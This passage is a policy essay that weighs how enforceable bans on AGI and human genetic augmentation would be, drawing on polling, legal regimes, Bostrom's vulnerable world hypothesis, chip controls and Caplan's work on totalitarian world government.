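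Polls suggest that parents want protection from disease much more than they want higher intelligence. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But a median of only 14 percent approved of editing to make a baby more intelligent. India was an exception, with 64 percent in favour.

Such answers depend heavily on the question. Undark reports that in 16 of the same 20 countries, most people called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, although treating a baby would require that research. People may also change their minds once others start using a method. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would use augmentation reluctantly, because they felt pressure to keep up. If so, keeping augmentation rare would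 also help keep demand low.

### Why it would be harder to police than AGI

A government that wanted to stop strong augmentation would have to deal with several different techniques, most of which medicine also needs:

| Route | Medical use of the same techniques | Main legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Avoiding inherited disease | Legal in the United States, restricted in Britain and Germany |
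| Repeated selection using IVG | Treating infertility | Few specific rules, though Britain bars lab-grown eggs and sperm from treatment |
| Chromosome selection | Avoiding inherited disease, if it works | Unclear whether bans on editing cover it |
| Germline editing | Preventing inherited disease | At least 75 countries prohibit its use in pregnancies |
| Drugs, implants and transplants in adults | Treating disease and injury | Regulated as medicine |

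Banning one route would leave the others open. A worldwide ban on editing, for example, wouldn't prevent repeated selection. Progress on one route also helps the others, because all the strong genetic routes need better ways to handle stem cells, eggs or embryos.

The medical case differs greatly between routes. Parents need editing rather than embryo selection to avoid passing on a single-gene disease only when every embryo would inherit it. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. There may be more such cases elsewhere. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) estimated that up to 200 couples in India were certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and that possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa were certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

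A ban on editing would deny treatment to few families today. Berry argued that germline modification is useful only for enhancement. Banning IVG would do much more medical harm, because IVG could help large numbers of infertile people. Editing would also become harder to ban if it could greatly reduce the risk of common conditions such as heart disease.

Benson-Tilsen expects this shared medical demand to make the legal obstacles manageable. In the *FAQ*, he argues that scientists, funders, parents and regulators all have reasons to make the techniques work for health. Millions of people have already had babies through IVF, so genetic augmentation would be a small change to a procedure familiar to parents. Medical demand is a good reason to expect the capability to keep improving, but governments could still forbid its use for intelligence. For example, a clinic can sequence an embryo's DNA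 and tell the parents only about its risk of disease.

That restriction is hard to enforce, because the data needed to predict disease can also predict intelligence. An ordinary laptop can calculate a polygenic score for either. Some British IVF patients have bypassed their country's rules by obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for scoring. To prevent this, a government would have to stop clinics from collecting such detailed data or stop parents from getting it.

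A ban would have a few points of control, but none as strong as the supply of AI chips. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and the related technique of prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline. This could deter a company that needs legal protection and outside investors, but patents expire, and a secret clinic could ignore them. Governments can also revoke doctors' licences and inspect fertility clinics, though inspectors can't easily tell an illegal IVF cycle from a legal one from the equipment.

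Parents could also travel abroad. Preventive's co-founder has suggested that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle, and at that price travel would be a substantial part of the total cost. Countries could punish citizens for using foreign clinics, as Italy has done for surrogacy since 2024, but prosecutors would need evidence of what the clinic did. A child's DNA would not reveal embryo selection, because a selected embryo has an ordinary mixture of its parents' genes. Hundreds of edits would show up if investigators compared the child's DNA with the parents', but a few might be hard to distinguish from the dozens of new mutations that every child has.

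A country could also become a destination for heritable editing almost unnoticed. In 2024 South Africa revised its research guidelines in a way that appeared to permit it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how two researchers drew attention to the change and warned of "scientific tourism". The head of the council responsible for the guidelines then said that national law still prohibited heritable editing, and the council dropped the disputed section, according to *Section on heritable human genome editing withdrawn* (2025). Outside scrutiny worked only because South Africa's government didn't want to attract clinics offering heritable editing.

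*Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes differences in countries' values and health needs as a central problem for international rules. A country with many carriers of a serious disease, or a public that favours enhancement, would have more reason to leave a treaty.

The long wait for results makes augmentation less attractive to governments than AGI. A leader who started a national programme would probably be out of office before the first children finished school, and rivals would have about 20 years to respond. But companies wouldn't have to wait, because parents would pay for the treatment long before anyone knew how well it had worked. A ban on augmentation would therefore face less pressure from military competition than a ban on AGI, but more from private customers.

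### Rare use or no use

Police could close a large illegal business much more easily than they could prevent a few secret treatments. Suppose each family that an illegal clinic treats has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, perhaps through a complaint, a medical emergency or a boastful relative. The clinic would then have an 82 percent chance of treating ten families without being caught (0.98^10), but only a 13 percent chance of treating 100. On average it would treat 50 families before the police closed it.

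Whether that is good enough depends on how many augmented children it takes to matter. If a method added an average of 50 IQ points, as in the earlier example, about a quarter of the children would have an IQ of 160 or more, and about one in 21 would have 175 or more. Without augmentation, only about 4,000 of the babies born worldwide each year would reach 160, and about 37 would reach 175.

| Augmented children a year | With an IQ of 160 or more | With an IQ of 175 or more |
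|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 76 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 760 |

If the ban held illegal use to 1,600 children a year, or 32 new clinics every year treating 50 children each, illegal use would increase the number of people with IQs of at least 160 by only a tenth. But it would triple the number with IQs of at least 175. A ban strict enough to stop a broad rise in ability may therefore still allow a noticeable rise at the very top, and a larger one if a method adds 100 points instead of 50.

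Augmented people can't multiply the way software can. A person with a genetic gain of 50 points who has children with an unaugmented partner passes on half of it on average, or 25 points. The changes would persist in later generations but become more diluted unless augmented people mostly had children together or used the technology again.

A government that openly allowed augmentation would be a much greater threat to a ban than illegal clinics. India has more than 20 million births a year, and its guidelines against heritable editing would be easier to change than a law. If it legalised a method that raised IQ by 50 points and one in a thousand families used it, more than 20,000 augmented children would be born there each year. About 5,000 of them would have IQs of at least 160, more than would otherwise be born in the whole world. Foreign customers would add to the total.

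Whether a ban could succeed despite rare violations depends on the reason for it. People who think it is wrong to edit any child's genes, or who want to protect every child from an unsafe experiment, would count each birth of an edited child as a failure. By that standard, the ban on heritable editing failed in 2018. Someone who wants to prevent strong augmentation can accept a few hundred illegal births a year if the gains aren't extreme.

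The second standard is the right one for judging whether strong augmentation is inevitable. A ban could meet it despite frequent small violations, for as long as no large country permitted augmentation. A ban on AGI might fail after a single successful violation, so it would need much stricter enforcement, although inspectors would have far fewer places to check.

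## Whether a lasting ban requires a totalitarian world government

A ban on AGI wouldn't need a totalitarian government as long as building AGI takes a large stock of scarce chips. If a few people with ordinary computers could build it, governments would have to watch almost everyone. A ban on augmentation could survive many violations, so it would need less surveillance, but every large country would have to cooperate. A totalitarian world government might not keep either ban, because its rulers would have strong reasons to use both technologies themselves.

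### Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the strongest argument that only an extremely powerful government could stop a dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

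Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If a government banned nuclear physics, students would guess why, and some would tell their friends. Banning glass would still leave pieces of it all over the landscape. Bostrom thinks enforcement would take paid informants, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. Real bombs need materials that are hard to make, which he attributes to luck.

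His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose it.
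- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change people's motives enough, so he concentrates on policing and governance. To show how far policing might go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 a person each year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, which Bostrom puts at less than 1 percent of world GDP. He thinks the savings from lower crime could exceed the cost.

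The other costs are harder to measure. A despot could use the system to crush a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. People might stop saying anything unusual. If followers of a harmful ideology took over a world government, no other country would be left to show that a better system was possible. Bostrom calls even a system that governments built but rarely used "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system. A state with real checks of that kind would not be totalitarian, because independent powers would remain, but he leaves open how likely such checks are in practice.

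Bostrom says that a general defence against anything people might invent would require both extreme policing and strong global governance. He doesn't say whether the world should build such a system, and he treats the vulnerable world hypothesis itself as an open question. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him as saying that mass surveillance is necessary in general. A ban on one known technology is a much narrower task than a general defence. Bostrom thinks halting all technological research would itself be a catastrophe, but that it can make sense to give up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply.

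He also distinguishes technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction from those that tempt powerful states or companies to take dangerous risks. Extreme policing is mainly a response to the first kind. The second kind requires global governance, and his real-world example is a race to build superintelligence. Controlling AGI therefore depends on diplomacy while it is expensive to build, and comes to depend on policing individuals as it gets cheaper.

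### Cheaper projects mean more people to watch

Suppose a thousand organisations could afford an AGI project that costs $1 billion, and that each tenfold fall in the cost lets ten times as many people or groups afford one. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of them tries to build AGI illegally each year, and that a single success ends the ban. To keep the ban's annual failure probability at 0.5 percent, the police could miss only a small share of the attempts:

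| Cost of a project | People or groups able to afford it | Attempts a year | Share the police could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 20 |
| $100 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| $10 million | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1 million | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 in 20 million |

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why cheap projects are so much harder to stop. The police have to watch more people and miss a smaller share of them. Cheap projects are also easier to hide. A billion-dollar data centre needs a large power supply and many contractors, whereas a $1,000 project might need only a computer in a bedroom.

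No police force is close to accurate enough for the last row. As Bostrom notes, even well-run states fail to prevent all murders. Harsh punishment would reduce attempts, but some people would think they could escape detection or would not care. If AGI ever became this cheap, the case for something like the Panopticon would be strong, though even that might fail.

### How long control of chips would be enough

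For now, a ban could work by controlling scarce chips, much as nuclear controls work by restricting scarce uranium and plutonium. Governments would also have to keep track of AI researchers, but if there were 20,000 of them, that would be one person in 400,000 worldwide, far from watching everyone. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

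Scher and colleagues think a ban carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence and could gain unrivalled military and economic power. This is a good argument against assuming that freedom is safe without a ban. But it applies only if somebody can control the superintelligence, which they doubt. It also compares the present course with a new ban, and after fifty years a ban might need much more intrusive enforcement.

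The time before AGI becomes cheap depends on how well the ban slows research. If a project costs $1 billion when the ban begins, the cost falls as follows:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $1,000 | Years until it costs $1,000 if chip prices also halve every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 1.3 times | 26 | 53 | 28 |
| 1.05 times | 142 | 283 | 49 |

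A ban on AI research would not be enough by itself. Even if algorithms never improved again, the cost of computing would fall a millionfold in about 60 years if chip prices halved every three years. To make the ban last a century without mass surveillance, governments would probably also have to stop chips from getting much cheaper, which would affect almost everyone who uses a computer.

The cost can't fall forever, but nobody knows where it would stop. If AGI could never cost less than $100 million, chip controls might last indefinitely. The human brain is a reason to think the minimum could be much lower. By Cotra's central estimate, a brain does roughly as much computation as one H100 at half its top speed. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain could therefore do 30 years' worth of human learning in about two years on 16 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues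 would leave unmonitored. Cotra's estimate could be far off, and nobody may ever find such an algorithm. Chip controls look like a way to hold off AGI for decades without tyranny, but there is little reason to be confident they would work for centuries.

### Policing augmentation

A ban on augmentation couldn't rely on restricting a scarce input like chips, but it could still work despite a few violations. Bostrom similarly argues that if a technology does harm only when very many people use it, as with a severe form of pollution, governments can tolerate a few violators and punish them afterwards.

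Suppose 160,000 families a year would use a strong augmentation method if it were legal, and a ban could tolerate 1,600 augmented children a year. The ban would have to prevent 99% of cases. That is demanding, but licensing clinics, protecting whistleblowers and prosecuting doctors might achieve it without cameras in people's homes.

Strong genetic augmentation could also be easier to detect than weak augmentation, because repeated selection could give a child a higher genetic score than anyone has ever had. A government that sequenced every newborn's DNA could identify such a child. At $200 each, sequencing the 130 million babies born worldwide each year would cost $26 billion, about 2 percent of the cost of the Panopticon. Sequencing would seriously invade privacy and give governments a valuable database to misuse, but it would not interfere with most of social life. It would not detect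 ordinary embryo selection or treatments for adults.

Governments that banned augmentation could not use their own police to stop it in a large country that allowed it. They would have to offer that country something in return for a ban or put pressure on it, perhaps for decades, while it insisted that it was only practising medicine. A world government could force it to comply, but so could a sufficiently united group of democracies and dictatorships whose members cared enough to accept the cost of sanctions.

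### Whether a world tyranny could arise and last

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the possibility of a totalitarian world government in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In an Econlib post (2008), he quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that one will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork.

Caplan's 5 percent over a thousand years is about half a percent per century if spread evenly. But a government could enforce a durable ban without lasting a millennium. If only one in five totalitarian world governments lasted that long, his figure would imply about a 25 percent chance that at least one emerges in the next thousand years, or roughly 3 percent per century. On that assumption, such a government is unlikely to emerge in time to stop technologies that may arrive this century.

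Such a government would also have to survive. Caplan notes in extracts published on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Hitler's fell after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's main problem is succession. It needs future leaders who share its beliefs. But while freer countries exist, it must let those people learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind. Caplan therefore considers moves towards world government the greatest political danger, and anything that solves the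 succession problem the greatest technological danger.

There have been too few totalitarian regimes to estimate reliably how long one would last, but their record allows a rough estimate. Counting Stalin's rule from 1928, the most totalitarian periods in Germany, the Soviet Union and China lasted about 12, 25 and 27 years. Three endings in 64 years imply that such a regime has a 4.7 percent chance of ending each year and only a 9 percent chance of lasting 50 years. North Korea is an important exception. Its regime dates from 1948 and has survived two successions from father to son. Including its 78 years lowers the annual chance of ending to 2.1 percent and raises the chance of lasting 50 years to 34 percent. A ban that depended on such a regime would therefore have at least a 2 percent chance of failing each year, unless the next government chose to keep it.

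Repression can also make a government govern worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power later worse for him. The dictator then values loyalty over competence, which makes disastrous decisions more likely. A world government would have no neighbours to invade, but it could still make a mistake as disastrous as Mao's Great Leap Forward, and no other country could send help. Officials chosen for loyalty might also be bad at finding secret AI projects, or too frightened to report them.

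*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Stephen Clare, 80,000 Hours, 2024) describes two obstacles to a lasting world tyranny. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. Clare thinks one totalitarian power is unlikely to achieve such dominance, and nuclear weapons are a good reason to agree.

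People who campaign for a global ban could still accidentally make tyranny more likely. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify a world government that then turned totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by such a government would have nowhere else to go. These are good reasons to keep a ban narrow. A treaty that covered only AI would leave its members free to differ on taxes, religion and almost everything else, and their citizens could still move between them.

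### Using AI to make a tyranny permanent

AI could remove several of these obstacles. Clare suggests it could give one state a decisive military and economic advantage, help that state find dissidents, and solve the succession problem if rulers encoded their ideology and goals into an AI system that outlived them.

Some writers think societies could become stable for billions of years in this way, a possibility they call lock-in. Holden Karnofsky popularised the idea on the blog Cold Takes, but named it as a weak point of his argument in the post *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later wrote a fuller account with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed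 set of goals and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more.

The argument relies on computers' ability to copy information exactly and correct errors. Suppose a government stores seven copies of its goals, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year, and resets them all every year to the version that most of them share. The goals are lost only if at least four copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about one in three million, which makes the system more reliable than any human institution.

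But preserving a text doesn't settle how to apply it to situations nobody imagined when it was written. The copies may also share a flaw that could make them all fail together. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum asks for any plausible way to keep people oppressed for more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. A ban that lasted even four generations would count as durable, so a tyranny could matter a great deal without being permanent.

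The larger difficulty is that an AI able to govern a changing world for generations would almost certainly be AGI. Rulers who used one to solve the succession problem would break their own ban, even if they kept AGI from everyone else. Rulers without AGI would face the same succession problem as Stalin and Mao. A tyranny could therefore monopolise AGI for much longer than it could prevent it from being built.

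Surveillance requires less advanced AI than governing does. If an AI system monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each day, it would raise 800,000 false alarms a day. If each officer checked eight a day, this would take 100,000 officers, which a world government could easily afford. Such a system might be good enough to detect an unlicensed laboratory.

The monitoring AI would have much more trouble spotting AI research, because someone inventing a better algorithm looks much like anyone else at a desk. To tell whether a page of mathematics was a step towards AGI, it would have to understand the research nearly as well as the people doing it. By November 2026, AI was already speeding up research at leading companies, so a government might be able to use an existing model for this. But the same model could also help people break the ban, and anyone running a secret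 project would want to steal it.

### Whether a tyranny would keep the ban

A world dictator would have good reason to enforce a ban on AGI sincerely. With no foreign rival to race against, such a ruler would have little more to gain from AGI and could lose everything to a system nobody could control.

However, some people within a totalitarian world government might have reasons to break the ban. An ageing dictator might want AGI to find a cure, or to protect the regime after their death. A faction planning a coup might build it in secret. Under an ordinary treaty, foreign inspectors and spies could expose such a project, but a world government would have no foreigners to check it. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme even though powerful rivals were looking for signs of one.

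Augmentation would appeal even more to a totalitarian government. In a passage from his chapter quoted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggests that such a government could use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party or, more ambitiously, take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens. He thinks a secret doubter would then soon be very unlikely to rise to the top. One reply to the sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum also raises the possibility of a world government making people more docile.

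Breeding for loyalty might not work. Caplan notes that political views are partly genetic, but loyalty depends heavily on circumstances and would probably be harder to predict than intelligence. Still, a tyranny that wanted able engineers and obedient citizens would have obvious reasons to research the genetics of both traits. It would probably forbid parents to choose their children's genes and choose them itself. If it raised the intelligence of many children, the ban on strong augmentation would have failed even if it remained law.

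### Bans without a world government

Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could provide enough global governance to deal with a dangerous technology, if it could impose its will on the rest of the world in an emergency. Such a country could be a democracy and could let other countries run most of their own affairs. But nobody could inspect it, so everyone else would have to trust it not to build AGI. Today, neither the United States nor China can force the other to accept a ban.

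An agreement between the two does not require trust, since each can inspect the other, but it fails if either one leaves. If each country had a 1 percent chance of leaving in any year, the agreement would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 61 percent for a ban that depended on one country with the same chance of giving up. Mutual inspection is worth that added risk if it reduces cheating enough. Other countries would have little say, which is a real objection, but a two-power agreement falls well short of a totalitarian world government.

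A moral taboo would reduce the number of people who want to break the ban. Bostrom thinks this does little against technologies that let individuals destroy civilisation. Halving the number of people willing to do so might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would take. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of the six factors of ten, or 5 percent of the probability.

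A taboo that stopped 90 percent of attempts to build AGI would offset a single tenfold fall in the cost of a project. That would gain about two years if efficiency tripled every year, or about nine years if it improved by a factor of 1.3 a year. A taboo among AI researchers could gain more time while few people have the necessary skills, because a secret project would struggle to recruit them.

A taboo would do much more to prevent strong augmentation. If half as many parents wanted it, there would be about half as many augmented children. Most countries already disapprove of heritable editing, and doctors who care about their reputations have a reason to refuse to do it. The taboo would weaken if a safe method appeared and admired families used it. While it lasted, it could also lead people to treat augmented children cruelly.

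For AGI, the best alternative to tyranny is probably an agreement between the United States and China that controls chips and restricts research. It might work for several decades before cheap computing forced governments to choose between mass surveillance and giving up the ban. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely before then, governments could lift the ban and might never face that choice.
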